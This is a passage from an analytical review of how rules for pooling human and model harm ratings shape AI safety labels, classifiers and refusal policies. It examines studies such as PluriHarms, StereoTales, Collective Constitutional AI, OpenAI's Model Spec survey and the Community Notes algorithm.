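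One proposal is to add the rules of underrepresented groups to the majority's rules, so that the policy also flags what these groups would flag. This resembles the any-flag rule, with groups in place of raters, and it adds false alarms in the same way. Fitted rules can mark a conversation as unsafe but never as safe, so a group that finds the majority too strict can't use this method to make the policy more lenient.

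### Harm ratings from 0 to 100

A safe/unsafe label doesn't show how harmful a rater thinks something is. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PLURIHARMS*, had 100 people in the United States rate the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100 for how harmful a helpful and accurate answer would be. The example for 0 was a question about the weather in Seattle, and the example for 100 was a request for help with trafficking children. Raters placed everything else according to their own values, so a rating of 50 has no agreed meaning.

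A language model wrote 11 versions of each of 5,692 seed prompts, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, and an algorithm picked 150 of these versions. By design, 64% came from the three middle levels of intended harm. The prompts therefore do not resemble ordinary traffic. Raters agreed well on the extremes, giving average ratings of 92 to three clearly harmful control prompts and 7 to three clearly benign ones. Ratings varied most for prompts in the middle and upper-middle of the intended harm range.

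Li and colleagues then tested how much of the variation in ratings they could explain with different kinds of information:

| Information used | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Rater traits, such as age, education and moral values | 2% |
| Rater traits and their interactions | 7% |
| Prompt features, such as the type of harm | 27% |
| Rater traits and prompt features together | 31% |

Prompts involving direct dangers, such as self-harm or harm to children, got higher ratings. People with more experience of toxic behavior online also gave higher ratings, while men, liberals and more educated people tended to give lower ones. The 2% for traits looks low partly because a rater's traits can only explain why that person's ratings are higher or lower overall, and most of the variation is between prompts. Even so, a developer who balances a panel by demographics will probably capture only a small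 part of the disagreement.

Some of the unexplained variation comes from individual raters' stable habits, which are lost in the average. When Li and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 one person's ratings of 100 prompts, it predicted that person's ratings of the other 50 with an average error of about 20 points. When they gave it the average ratings of all raters instead, the error was about 25 points. Some of the improvement may come from learning that a person tends to use high numbers.

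Majority voting avoids contradictions if raters differ only in how strict they are on a shared scale of severity. PluriHarms offers some evidence against such a scale. For example, raters who put more weight on authority and power than on universalism and benevolence reacted more strongly than others to sexual content but less strongly to harm to children. However, these effects were tiny. The largest changed ratings by less than 0.04 standard deviations when the trait and the prompt feature each rose by one standard deviation. These are averages across many raters, and individuals may differ much more.

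### Inconsistent raters: noise or a viewpoint?

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many ratings do not express a preference, because people answer questions on which they have no settled view. In the clearest example, from a dataset of chatbot conversation ratings called PRISM, one person rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a polite greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 at different times. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 such repeats, but they picked cases where the scores differed by at least 15 points, so the examples do not show how common the problem is.

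PluriHarms has no repeated prompts, so each rater's consistency was checked on pairs of similar prompts. In three pairs judged to be equivalent, a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points 17% of the time. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded version. In four other pairs, one prompt seemed worse than the other. Raters scored the worse prompt more than 15 points higher 27% of the time and more than 15 points lower 8% of the time. Large reversals were therefore uncommon in these pairs, although a single researcher decided which prompt was worse.

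The paper also reports that 240 of the 673 comparisons, or 36%, were inconsistent. But this counts every difference of at least 15 points, including 106 where the rater gave the worse prompt the higher score, as expected. If those 106 are not counted as inconsistent, the rate is 20%.

The paper's main results use another measure, which compares how much a rater's scores vary within one theme, such as self-harm, with how much they vary in general:

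inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme ÷ average variance of equally large random sets of the rater's scores.

Three language models assigned the themes, and Ghafouri and colleagues kept only the labels on which all three agreed. They calculated the ratio only for themes on which a rater had scored at least five prompts. A ratio near 1 means that a rater's scores vary about as much within a theme as across randomly chosen prompts, which they interpret as a sign of weak or absent preferences. Most raters had an average ratio below 1.

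Raters with higher ratios tended to give lower harm scores (correlation −0.65). When the researchers split the raters at the median ratio, the more consistent half rated prompts 13 points higher on average. According to the paper, filtering out inconsistent raters shifts mean ratings by 13 points and flips the majority label on 18.6% of prompts.

Both figures appear to overstate the effect of filtering. The 13 points are the gap between the two halves of the raters. If the halves are equal in size, the average of all raters lies midway between them, so dropping the inconsistent half raises the average by only about 6.6 points.

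The label changes come from a simulation that repeatedly drew five raters and labeled a prompt harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the consistent half changed the label on 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11%. Drawing only from the inconsistent half changed it on 11 prompts. The two counts add up to 28 prompts, or 18.7%, so the headline figure probably combines the results of two opposite filters. If a developer removed the inconsistent half, 11% of the labels would change.

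Removing half the raters at random would also change some labels. If 52 of 100 raters call a prompt harmful, a majority of a random 50 will call it harmless about 27% of the time. PluriHarms has many borderline prompts, so its labels should flip more easily than those of a typical dataset.

Even if filtering flips only 11% of labels, it matters whether it removes noise or a viewpoint. The ratio can't show which, because it measures how far a rater judges by topic. Suppose a dataset has six prompts about drugs and six about privacy, and half of each set are mild and half dangerous. One rater gives every drug prompt 80 and every privacy prompt 30, so their ratio is 0. Another gives every mild prompt 10 and every dangerous prompt 90, whatever the topic. The second rater's standard is just as stable, but their ratio is about 1.1. PluriHarms deliberately includes both milder and more harmful prompts,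 so raters who respond to that difference may look inconsistent.

This could also explain why raters with high ratios are more permissive. People who react mainly to the topic may give high scores to any prompt that mentions child abuse or explosives, while people who look at what the user asks for may consider many of the same prompts harmless. Filtering would then remove the second group's view and make the model refuse more often.

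Noise could produce the same correlation. If attentive raters mostly score prompts above 50, careless raters who click near the middle of the scale will have lower averages. Li and colleagues excluded eight people who failed attention checks, but such checks miss some careless raters.

Ghafouri and colleagues find that demographic and psychological traits barely predict a rater's ratio. Filtering raters by this ratio is therefore unlikely to remove one demographic group, but it could still remove people who share an opinion. In their statistical model, the ratio also appears to vary more between themes (estimated variance 0.036) than between raters (0.008). A theme may have a high ratio because its prompts differ widely in severity, which is a poor reason to discard anyone's labels.

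Repeating prompts would be a better test. A rater who gives the same permissive scores a week later has a view, while one whose scores change widely probably doesn't. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. In their example, repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. Repeats can't identify raters who consistently take "harmful" to mean something different from what the developer intended. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether filtering or reweighting raters improves the reward model.

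### People and language models as raters

Developers often replace some of their human raters with language models, which tend to agree with one another more than people do. In *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) compared human and model ratings of social stereotypes. They had 23 language models write stories about a character with one fixed attribute, such as a high income, and recorded which other attributes appeared unusually often. This produced 1,580 associations, including one between high income and being Jewish. People and the same 23 models then rated, on a five-point scale, whether each association reinforces a harmful stereotype.

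The human panel consisted of 247 people in the United Kingdom, about 90% of them white. Each person rated 50 associations, so each association received about eight human ratings. The models rated every association three times.

Average human and model ratings had a rank correlation of 0.62. It would probably be somewhat higher with more human raters, because an average of eight ratings is imprecise. The models' ratings were only 0.11 points lower overall, but they used the top rating about a third as often as people did. The models also disagreed less with one another about each association, although their average ratings varied more across associations. This is possible because opposing ratings can average out to the middle of the scale, while raters who agree can have averages much closer to either end. For example, if four people rate an association 5 and four rate it 1, their average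 is 3.

The models share biases, so their agreement does not by itself show that their labels are more accurate. Compared with people, they gave lower harm ratings to stereotypes about age, religion, immigration, education and income, and higher ones to stereotypes about gender. After Le Jeune and colleagues adjusted for how harsh each model was overall, this pattern was similar across model providers. A majority vote among 23 models with the same bias could therefore be much less reliable than one would expect from so many models.

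The differences between people and models are not necessarily model errors, because Le Jeune and colleagues treat the human panel as a reference point, not as moral truth, and people from another country might give different ratings. The study concerns stereotypes, so its results may not hold for requests about weapons or drugs, where raters need technical knowledge to judge the danger. It shows that replacing people with models can change which harms a policy treats as serious, as well as how much raters disagree.

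### What it would take to count contradictions and cycles

Agreement on single questions does not determine how often majority labels contradict a policy, because that depends on which answers each rater gives together. Suppose a policy requires refusal when a request gives real capability and shows intent. If 80% of raters find capability and 80% find intent, at least 60% must find both, so the majority can't contradict the policy. If the shares are 70% each, anywhere from 40% to 70% of raters may find both, so a contradiction is possible. With two criteria, the shares must add up to more than 150% to rule out a contradiction.

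Majority labels can contradict a policy. For example, if a policy calls a reply unsafe whenever it falls into at least one category, the labels contradict it when most raters find a reply unsafe but no category has majority support. To count such contradictions, a developer needs the same people to judge both the criteria and the verdict. PluriHarms raters gave one grade per prompt, so the dataset can't provide these judgments. DICES comes closer, because its raters judged categories such as bias and profanity, and the dataset also has an overall safety judgment for each rater.

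Anyone with the full dataset could count such cases. They would first have to check that each rater's overall judgment follows from that rater's category judgments, since a person may object to something that no category covers. The count would show how often contradictions arise under a policy where meeting any one criterion is enough to make content harmful, but not under a policy where criteria such as capability and intent must both hold.

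Counting majority cycles requires rankings, which can be derived from PluriHarms because each rater scored all 150 prompts for harm. The scores rank the prompts except where they tie. The prompts form 551,300 sets of three, each of which could be checked for a majority cycle. A low count would be consistent with raters sharing a scale of severity.

A developer choosing among a refusal, a partial answer and a full answer needs to know how raters rank them for a given prompt, and harm scores don't show this. Two people may both score a question about toxic doses at 60 while one ranks a partial answer first and the other ranks it last. The direct way to learn their rankings is to ask for them. Asking 100 raters about 150 prompts each would produce 15,000 rankings, the same as the number of scores in PluriHarms.

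## Comparisons of aggregation rules on the same data

Researchers can study the effect of an aggregation rule by applying different rules to the same raters' judgments. They can compare the resulting labels directly, or train a model on each set of labels and compare the models. Comparing models is closer to what a developer cares about, but the training sets may differ in more than the aggregation rule.

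### Five ways to combine toxicity ratings

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses to prompts about gender on several five-point scales, including one for toxicity. The 1,761 prompt-response pairs received 5,475 toxicity ratings, about three per pair. Raters disagreed on about 85% of pairs.

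The researchers turned the toxicity ratings into five training sets and used DPO to fine-tune seven language models on each. GPT-4o-mini then scored the models' outputs for toxicity. The table shows the average change in toxicity score compared with the same models before fine-tuning.

| Training data | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Mean rating, rounded | −0.229 |
| Majority rating | −0.158 |
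| First rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only pairs on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues found that keeping every rating lowered toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. They conclude that disagreement carries useful information, which majority voting discards.

Unless the five training sets were equally large, the amount of data could explain part of the gap. Keeping every rating gives 5,475 labels, while a majority vote gives at most 1,761 and full agreement leaves about 260. Comparing the mean with the first rater's rating is fairer, since each gives one label per pair. The mean did much better, so averaging probably helps in itself, though it may do so by cancelling out careless ratings rather than by preserving minority views. Majority voting also suits a five-point scale badly. Three raters who answer 1, 2 and 5 have no majority, and when two answer 1, the result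 is 1 whether the third answers 2 or 5.

The experiment also can't show which rule represents the raters best, because it measures only toxicity. A model that refused every request would score very well.

### Majority labels and overconfidence

Muhumuza and colleagues tested how majority labels affect a classifier's confidence, using the HateXplain posts. They trained three versions of BERT, a small language model from 2018. The first was trained on majority labels. The second was trained on soft labels, so a post that two raters called hate speech and one called offensive counted as 67% hate speech and 33% offensive. The third had a separate output for each of 106 raters and averaged the predictions. Raters disagreed on about half of the roughly 1,900 test posts.

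| | Majority labels | Soft labels | One output per rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all posts | 69.1% | 69.1% | 68.8% |
| Accuracy where raters agreed | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy where raters split | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Accuracy on split posts labelled "offensive" | 45.4% | 46.2% | 24.5% |
| Average confidence when wrong about hate versus offensive | 71% | 65% | 50% |

The last row covers posts that some raters called hate speech and the rest called offensive. If a developer sent every prediction with less than 60% confidence to a human reviewer, the reviewer would see a mistake of average confidence from the per-rater classifier but not from the majority-trained one.

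Majority voting itself produces some of this overconfidence. Suppose two thirds of all possible raters would call a post hate speech and the rest would call it offensive. A majority of three random raters then calls it hate speech 74% of the time. A classifier that learned majority labels perfectly would be 74% confident, compared with 67% for one that learned soft labels perfectly. With a much larger panel, the majority-trained classifier would be almost certain, so adding raters makes the overconfidence worse if the developer keeps only the majority's choice.

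The per-rater classifier may be less confident partly because averaging 106 outputs makes any prediction less extreme. The confidence figures cover only misclassified posts, so they don't show whether this classifier is less confident about contested posts than about clear ones.

Muhumuza and colleagues argue that changes in training cannot repair these labels and that developers should change how they collect them, for example by using a graded harm scale. The accuracy figures probably measure agreement with the majority label, which is the label in dispute. If so, they are weak support for this argument. On a post with a 2–1 split, a rater picked at random from the post's own three would match the majority only 67% of the time, and soft labels have little chance to score better on this measure. The study also has only three raters per post, one dataset and one model family, and Muhumuza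 and colleagues accept that the results may not carry over to reward models.

Overall accuracy can barely change even when results on contested posts change a lot. The per-rater classifier's overall accuracy was only 0.3 points lower than the majority-trained classifier's, but the reported rates imply that it got about 78 fewer contested "offensive" posts right and about 40 more contested "normal" posts right.

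### Choosing whose judgments count

The per-rater classifier gives every rater's predicted judgment equal weight. *Jury learning*, which Mitchell Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, lets the developer choose the weights. A model predicts how each rater would judge an item. The developer decides which kinds of people sit on the jury, and the jurors' predicted judgments determine the label.

Suppose a model predicts that 80% of people who have experienced online harassment would call a reply harmful, compared with 40% of everyone else. If the first group makes up 10% of the jury, 44% of the jury would call the reply harmful and the system would allow it. If the group makes up half the jury, the figure is 60% and the system would block it. The system would block the reply whenever the group exceeded a quarter of the jury.

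This method gives up anonymity, but it makes the choice of weights visible, and the developer can change them without collecting new labels. It relies on accurate predictions of individual judgments, which are hardest to make on contested items. Muhumuza and colleagues call it a natural next test, but HateXplain has no demographic information about its raters.

In *There are no solutions, only trade-offs*, a 2024 workshop paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Yang, Gallé and Goldfarb-Tarrant examine aggregation methods on safety labels from demographically diverse raters. They find that the labels contradict each other and that existing methods for reconciling them do not remove the contradiction. The contradiction seems to be between raters' views of the same content, rather than between the collective labels and a written policy, so a rule can decide which view becomes the label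 without resolving the disagreement.

Yang and colleagues also find that labels depend on combinations of traits, and that existing aggregation methods erase these differences. Suppose 80% of younger women and older men flag a reply, but only 20% of younger men and older women do. If one panel is half younger women and half older men, and another is half younger men and half older women, both are balanced by gender and by age, but 80% of the first panel flags the reply and only 20% of the second does.

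Yang and colleagues suggest using measures of social welfare to see how much minority groups lose. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026), a paper on a different subject, defines three common ones. The utilitarian measure is the sum of everyone's welfare, the Nash measure is the product, and the egalitarian measure is the welfare of the worst-off person. In the following example, a person's welfare is the share of prompts on which they agree with the policy, and a minority makes up 10% of the population.

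| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the majority group | 90% | 80% |
| Agreement with the minority group | 10% | 70% |
| Utilitarian (average) | 82% | 79% |
| Nash (geometric mean) | 72% | 79% |
| Egalitarian (lowest) | 10% | 70% |

Policy A has the higher average, but the other two measures favor policy B.

*Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* points out that both measures are zero if one person has a welfare of zero, whatever happens to everyone else. This makes them useless for labelling one contested prompt at a time. Whether the model answers or refuses, at least one rater disagrees completely, so both choices score zero. To compare policies with these measures, a developer has to average over many prompts, and usually over groups of people. The choice of groups then affects the result.

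A developer could also train a model on the egalitarian measure. Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues proposed MaxMin-RLHF in 2024 to maximize reward for the group the model serves worst. Few studies seem to have tested this objective directly on safety labels from many raters.

Ali and colleagues trained separate models on the ratings of different groups, using the same number of ratings from each. Training on women's ratings lowered toxicity by 0.035 more than training on men's, which is less than half the gap between keeping every rating and majority voting. Black participants rated the same responses higher for emotional awareness than White participants did, yet models trained on Black participants' ratings scored lower on it. This may be because GPT-4o-mini did the scoring and its standard is closer to that of the White participants. To test whether a model serves a group better, researchers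 would need to ask members of that group.

### A logic solver for Reddit's moral verdicts

*Are You the A-hole?* (Munir, Rodoshi and colleagues, 2026) combines people's reasons instead of their verdicts. It uses a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and commenters judge who was in the wrong. The forum's official verdict is the one in the highest-scoring comment.

The method has three steps:

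1. GPT-5.1 reads each top-level comment and records whether, in the commenter's view, the poster caused harm, intended it, showed empathy and apologized. It also gives the comment five scores from 1 to 5 for the quality of its reasoning.
2. These scores determine the comment's weight. For harm and intent, the weight is (justification + deliberation) × freedom from bias, so it ranges from 2 to 50. Empathy and apology use a similar formula. A logic solver then looks for the set of four answers that contradicts the least total weight.
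3. A fixed table turns the four answers into a verdict. If there was no harm, the poster is not at fault. If the harm was intentional, the poster is at fault. If it was accidental, nobody is at fault when the poster showed empathy or apologized, and everybody is at fault otherwise.

Munir and colleagues' method is a premise-based rule with weighted votes, though it resembles the distance-based rule, which searches for the closest consistent set of judgments. They give the solver no fixed constraints linking the four questions, so every combination of answers is allowed. The solver therefore picks the answer with more weight on each question separately, and adding up the weights would give the same result.

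The solver's verdict differed from Reddit's in 372 of 600 posts (62%). Reddit's verdict comes from a single popular comment, so this figure doesn't measure how often the method departs from majority voting. Munir and colleagues also chose posts on which commenters were closely divided. If a post had only "at fault" and "not at fault" verdicts, the less common one had to make up at least 32% of the total. On such posts, even a majority vote could often differ from the top comment.

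Most of the changes went from "not at fault" to "at fault". Munir and colleagues attribute this to giving better reasoning more weight, but voting on each criterion separately could also cause some of the shift. A finding of fault requires both harm and intent, and each can pass even if most commenters don't accept both, as happened with the seven raters. Rerunning the method with equal weights would show how much the quality scores contribute.

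Three reviewers also judged 50 of the posts, and the solver's verdicts matched their judgment 86% of the time. With so few posts, the true rate could plausibly be from 74% to 93%. The reviewers did not see Reddit's verdict or the solver's answers to the four questions, but they may have seen the solver's final verdict, which could have influenced them.

The result still favors the solver over Reddit's top comment. If the two differed on 62% of these 50 posts as well, the reviewers agreed with Reddit on at most 52%, which is the 38% where the two verdicts matched plus the 14% where the reviewers rejected the solver's. But a majority vote among all the commenters might have matched the reviewers as often as the solver did.

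Agreement with reviewers also can't show that a rule is better in general, because the reviewers are another panel with its own standards. Munir and colleagues accept this and treat the 86% as a check that the results aren't an artifact of the method. *All that Agrees Is Not Gold* compares the DICES crowd raters with trust-and-safety experts on the same 350 conversations and finds systematic disagreement, related to the content and structure of the conversations. A rule that agrees well with the experts' labels could therefore agree less with the crowd's.

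DICES could support a cleaner comparison between voting on criteria and voting on verdicts. *DICES Dataset* (2023) computed each rater's overall safety rating from that rater's answers to 16 questions, rather than asking for it separately. One "yes" makes the conversation unsafe for that rater. Each verdict therefore follows from the rater's own answers, and anyone with the data could apply both rules to the same answers.

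The results could differ a great deal. Suppose each rater has a 5% chance of answering "yes" to each of the 16 questions, independently of the others. About 56% of raters would then have an overall rating of "unsafe", although only 5% would answer "yes" to any one question. A vote on the overall ratings would label the conversation unsafe, while a separate vote on each question would label it safe. Real answers to related questions tend to be correlated, so the actual gap is probably smaller.

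### Two raters, three ways to pool them

The aggregation rule seems to matter much less in a study of advice from chatbots. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, Ariel and Laban (2026) tested 18 models on 230 requests. They looked for responses that offered reassurance in place of useful help, or practical advice when the user only wanted sympathy. They each scored all 4,134 responses from 0 to 3, with 2 or more counting as a failure. They calculated failure rates under three rules, which required at least one score, the mean score or both scores to reach 2.

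| | Either score | Mean score | Both scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 models | 15.5% | 7.8% | 7.2% |
| Nemotron | 24.8% | 8.7% | 8.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 30.0% | 12.2% | 10.9% |
| GPT-4o | 18.4% | 11.8% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25.2% | 19.6% | 19.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 49.6% | 28.7% | 25.7% |

The either-score rule doubles the overall failure rate but ranks the 18 models similarly to the both-score rule, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Ariel and Laban conclude that the choice of rule changes the rates but not the ranking.

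The rules agree only on the broad ranking. Under every rule, nine models have failure rates below 8%, and the other nine have higher rates than any of them. The gap between these two groups accounts for much of the correlation between the rules' rankings. Among the nine worse models, the rank correlation between the both-score and either-score rules is only about 0.46. GPT-4o ranks worse than Nemotron if both scores must reach 2, but better if one is enough. The same change of rule moves GPT-4o-mini from second worst to sixth worst.

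The both-score and mean-score rules give similar results largely because of the scale. If one rater gives a 2 and the other gives a 1, the mean is 1.5, which does not count as a failure. The two rules can differ only when one rater gives a 3 and the other gives a 1.

The raters also had an unusually similar understanding of the task because they had written the scoring guide together. Ariel and Laban acknowledge that this makes high agreement almost inevitable. They had two independent raters score 191 of the responses, and those raters also agreed well. Raters who apply different values to harmful content would probably disagree more, which would widen the differences between the rates under the three rules.

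### When the rule changes a refusal

A developer who only wants to know which of two very different models fails more often can probably use any of these pooling rules. The choice of rule matters more when deciding what one model should refuse, because each label then counts individually. In Ariel and Laban's data, 54% of the responses that at least one rater marked as failures would pass if both raters had to mark a response as a failure for it to count as one.

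The aggregation rule makes little difference for prompts on which nearly everyone agrees. If 99% of possible raters would flag a prompt, three random raters all flag it 97% of the time. If half would flag it, three random raters disagree 75% of the time, and whenever they disagree, the any-flag and all-flag rules give opposite labels.

The effect on a trained classifier depends on whether the developer adjusts its threshold. Let *s* be the share of possible raters who would flag a prompt. If each training prompt gets three random raters, the chance of a "harmful" label is:

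- 1 − (1 − *s*)³ under the any-flag rule;
- 3*s*² − 2*s*³ under majority voting;
- *s*³ under the all-flag rule.

Suppose the classifier learns these probabilities accurately and the model refuses whenever the probability of "harmful" is at least 50%. The labelling rule alone then determines what share of possible raters would have to flag a prompt for the model to refuse it. That share is at least 21% under the any-flag rule, 50% under majority voting and 79% under the all-flag rule.

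However, all three probabilities rise with *s*, so the three classifiers rank prompts in the same order. A developer who used the any-flag rule can make the model refuse the same prompts as under majority voting by raising the threshold from 50% to 87.5%. For the all-flag rule, the equivalent threshold is 12.5%. With accurate probabilities, the choice among these rules therefore matters only if the developer leaves the threshold unchanged. Real classifiers estimate probabilities imperfectly, especially on contested content, so the sets of refused prompts would match only approximately.

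Reweighting groups of raters can change the order of the prompts, and changing the threshold can't undo that. Suppose 60% of a majority group and 10% of a minority group would flag prompt X, while 50% of the majority and 90% of the minority would flag prompt Y. If the minority makes up 10% of the panel, X gets more flags than Y (55% to 54%). If it makes up half the panel, Y gets more than X (70% to 35%). Voting on linked criteria can also change the order, because two prompts with the same share of votes for refusal can have very different votes on capability and intent.

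## Procedures that settle one policy in practice, and the case for more than one

Some developers and platforms let large groups of people shape their content rules directly. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organization, held a public vote on the principles for an AI model. In 2025, OpenAI surveyed people about how its models should behave. On the social network X, volunteers in the Community Notes program rate corrections to misleading posts, and an algorithm uses their ratings to select which corrections appear. The table describes all three as aggregation rules.

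| | Public constitution | OpenAI's survey | Community Notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges | 1,002 US adults | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Volunteers on X |
| What they judge | Statements about how an AI should behave | Four responses to a contested prompt | Notes that add context to posts |
| How their answers combine | Multiply the agreement rates of two opinion groups | Turn disagreements with the existing rules into proposals | Score the support that raters' viewpoints don't explain |
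| Who has the last word | The researchers who edit the statements | OpenAI's internal reviewers | An algorithm with thresholds set by the platform |
| Main axiom given up | Independence | Unanimity | Independence |

### A constitution from a public vote

Constitutional AI trains a language model on a written list of principles, called a constitution. A model compares pairs of responses according to the principles, and its choices replace human harm labels. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) drew the principles from the public. Their participants were representative of US adults by age, gender, income and geography, except that the researchers screened out people who hadn't recently read about or discussed generative AI.

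Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements, and after 30 votes they could add their own. They cast 38,252 votes and contributed 1,127 statements. The researchers cut these to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and anything they considered irrelevant. For example, they removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no way to report anything.

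Software then sorted participants into two opinion groups by their voting patterns, one nearly twice as large as the other. A statement's *group-aware consensus* is the share of one group that agrees with it multiplied by the share of the other group that does. Huang and colleagues took statements in descending order of score until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution, which put the cut-off at 0.723.

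A statement can therefore fail with more overall support than one that passes. Suppose group A makes up 65% of participants. If 98% of group A and 70% of group B agree with a statement, 88% of all participants support it, but it scores 0.69 and fails. A statement that 86% of each group supports scores 0.74 and passes.

The larger group can't pass a statement that the smaller one rejects, so *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) is only partly right to describe the process as a kind of majority rule. But the measure protects only groups that the software detects. If 5% of each group strongly object to a statement and everyone else agrees with it, the statement scores 0.90 and passes easily.

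Group-aware consensus is the Nash measure from the previous section applied to groups, and it gives both groups equal weight whatever their size. If agreement rates are similar, a vote from the smaller group counts nearly twice as much as one from the larger group. Anonymity still holds, because two participants could swap their entire voting records without changing the result. Independence fails, because the weight of a vote on one statement depends on which group the voter's other votes put them in.

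The researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as comparisons, which changed what some of them required. "The AI should never sexually harass users" is a ban, but the matching principle is to choose the response "least likely to be viewed as sexual harassment", which ranks responses without ruling any out.

Merging matters because each principle works like a vote in training. Halpern and colleagues point out that a constitution already results from one aggregation, and that someone must still resolve conflicts among its principles. The original Constitutional AI method draws a principle at random for each comparison, so an idea that appears in six principles has more influence than one that appears once. The word "harmless" appears six times in Anthropic's constitution, while Huang and colleagues tried to include each public idea only once.

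Participants never voted on what to do when principles conflict. One principle favors the most helpful response and another the least dangerous, and Huang and colleagues left that trade-off to the model. They acknowledge that such choices need much more human input. For a harm policy, this means the public chose the criteria but not how to combine them when deciding whether to refuse a request.

The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, which shared about half their concepts. The models did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and raters found them about equally helpful. The public model relied less on stereotypes in all nine categories of a bias test. Raters slightly preferred the other model on harmlessness, equivalent to choosing it in about 53% of comparisons. (The paper's table labels this score "harmfulness", but a higher score is better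 according to the text.) The public model also matched Americans' answers to political surveys less well, by 2 to 3 percentage points across the political spectrum, probably because it more often declined to give opinions.

The models also refused different prompts. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence, while the other refused. But the researchers wrote such prompts to bring out differences, and they had no direct measure of how well either model followed its constitution.

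Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that the constitution relies more on explained principles than on rigid rules, but keeps hard constraints such as a ban on helping with biological weapons. *Claude new constitution*, an unofficial copy of the announcement, mentions advice from experts in law, philosophy, theology and psychology. A developer that asks experts for advice instead of counting votes can decide how much weight to give each opinion.

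### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts that OpenAI had chosen because people might reasonably disagree about the best response. For each prompt, participants ranked four responses and explained their ranking. Three reflected different opinions about how to answer, and the fourth came from GPT-4o. Participants did not read the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave.

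A reasoning model then ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Most disagreements involved political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

It is hard to tell from the 80% agreement rate whether the Model Spec needs changing. Suppose the rate is measured over pairs of responses. If 80% of participants prefer the same response in each pair and the Model Spec always ranks that response higher, agreement is 80% and no other standard can do better. Agreement is also 80% if participants are unanimous on every pair but the Model Spec ranks the other response higher in one pair out of five. A change would bring the Model Spec closer to what people want only in the second case.

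OpenAI turned disagreements into proposals in two ways. The first was automated: a reasoning model suggested changes to the Model Spec, and OpenAI selected those that brought the Spec-based rankings closer to the participants'. This resembles Qiu's version of majority voting, which picks the candidate policy that matches the most sampled labels. The result depends on which prompts OpenAI chose and on how the ranking model interprets the Spec. In the second, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher inferred from one conversation that participants would want the model to recognize indirect signs of suicidal intent, a point the automated process missed.

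Internal reviewers made the final decisions. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI updated its guidelines on political content, declined to allow tailored political content, and deferred a decision on erotica. The public could therefore propose changes through the survey but not adopt them. Even unanimous support would not have bound OpenAI, so the procedure does not satisfy the unanimity condition.

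OpenAI had some reason to keep the final decision for itself. Participants judged single responses, and a political message that is harmless alone may be dangerous when a campaign sends a million tailored versions. They also judged erotica without having to consider children's safety or emotional reliance on the model. But OpenAI never asked participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* said the company was still investing in public feedback of this kind.

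### Notes that both sides find helpful

Community Notes began in 2021 as Birdwatch, on what was then Twitter. Contributors write notes to correct or add context to posts, and others rate whether the notes are helpful. Twitter originally showed a note if at least 84% of its ratings were "helpful", so a large enough group with one viewpoint could decide which notes appeared.

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe a replacement that looks for support from people who usually disagree. A rating is 1 if rater *u* finds note *n* helpful and 0 if not. The model predicts it as

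μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ,

where μ is a baseline for all ratings, iᵤ is the rater's leniency and iₙ is the note's quality. The last term is the match between the rater's viewpoint and the note's. It is positive when fᵤ and fₙ have the same sign and negative when they have opposite signs. The model learns all these numbers from the ratings alone, without any information about raters' politics. A note appears only if its quality score is at least 0.40.

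In the following example, raters on the left have a viewpoint of −1 and those on the right +1. All raters are equally lenient (iᵤ = 0), and the baseline is 0.2.

| | "Helpful" on the left | "Helpful" on the right | Raw support | Note's viewpoint | Quality | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 8 of 8 | 0 of 2 | 80% | −0.5 | 0.3 | No |
| Note B | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 70% | −0.1 | 0.5 | Yes |

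For note A, the model predicts 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 for raters on the left and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0 for those on the right, which matches the ratings exactly. Much of the note's support comes from the many raters who share its viewpoint, so it ranks below note B.

The real algorithm also penalizes large values, and the penalty on quality is five times the penalty on viewpoint. The model therefore attributes ratings to viewpoint where it can, so a note that every rater found helpful can still fail if those raters all come from one side. If ten raters on the left all found a note helpful and nobody on the right had rated it, the note's quality score would be only about 0.13.

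The example also shows how the algorithm violates independence. If the raters had judged *other* notes differently, the model might have put four of the eight supporters and one of the two opponents on the right. Note A would then have 80% support on each side, so its quality score would rise to 0.6 and it would appear, even though none of its own ratings had changed. A rater could try to exploit this by rating other notes as someone on the other side would, so that a later vote looks like support from that side.

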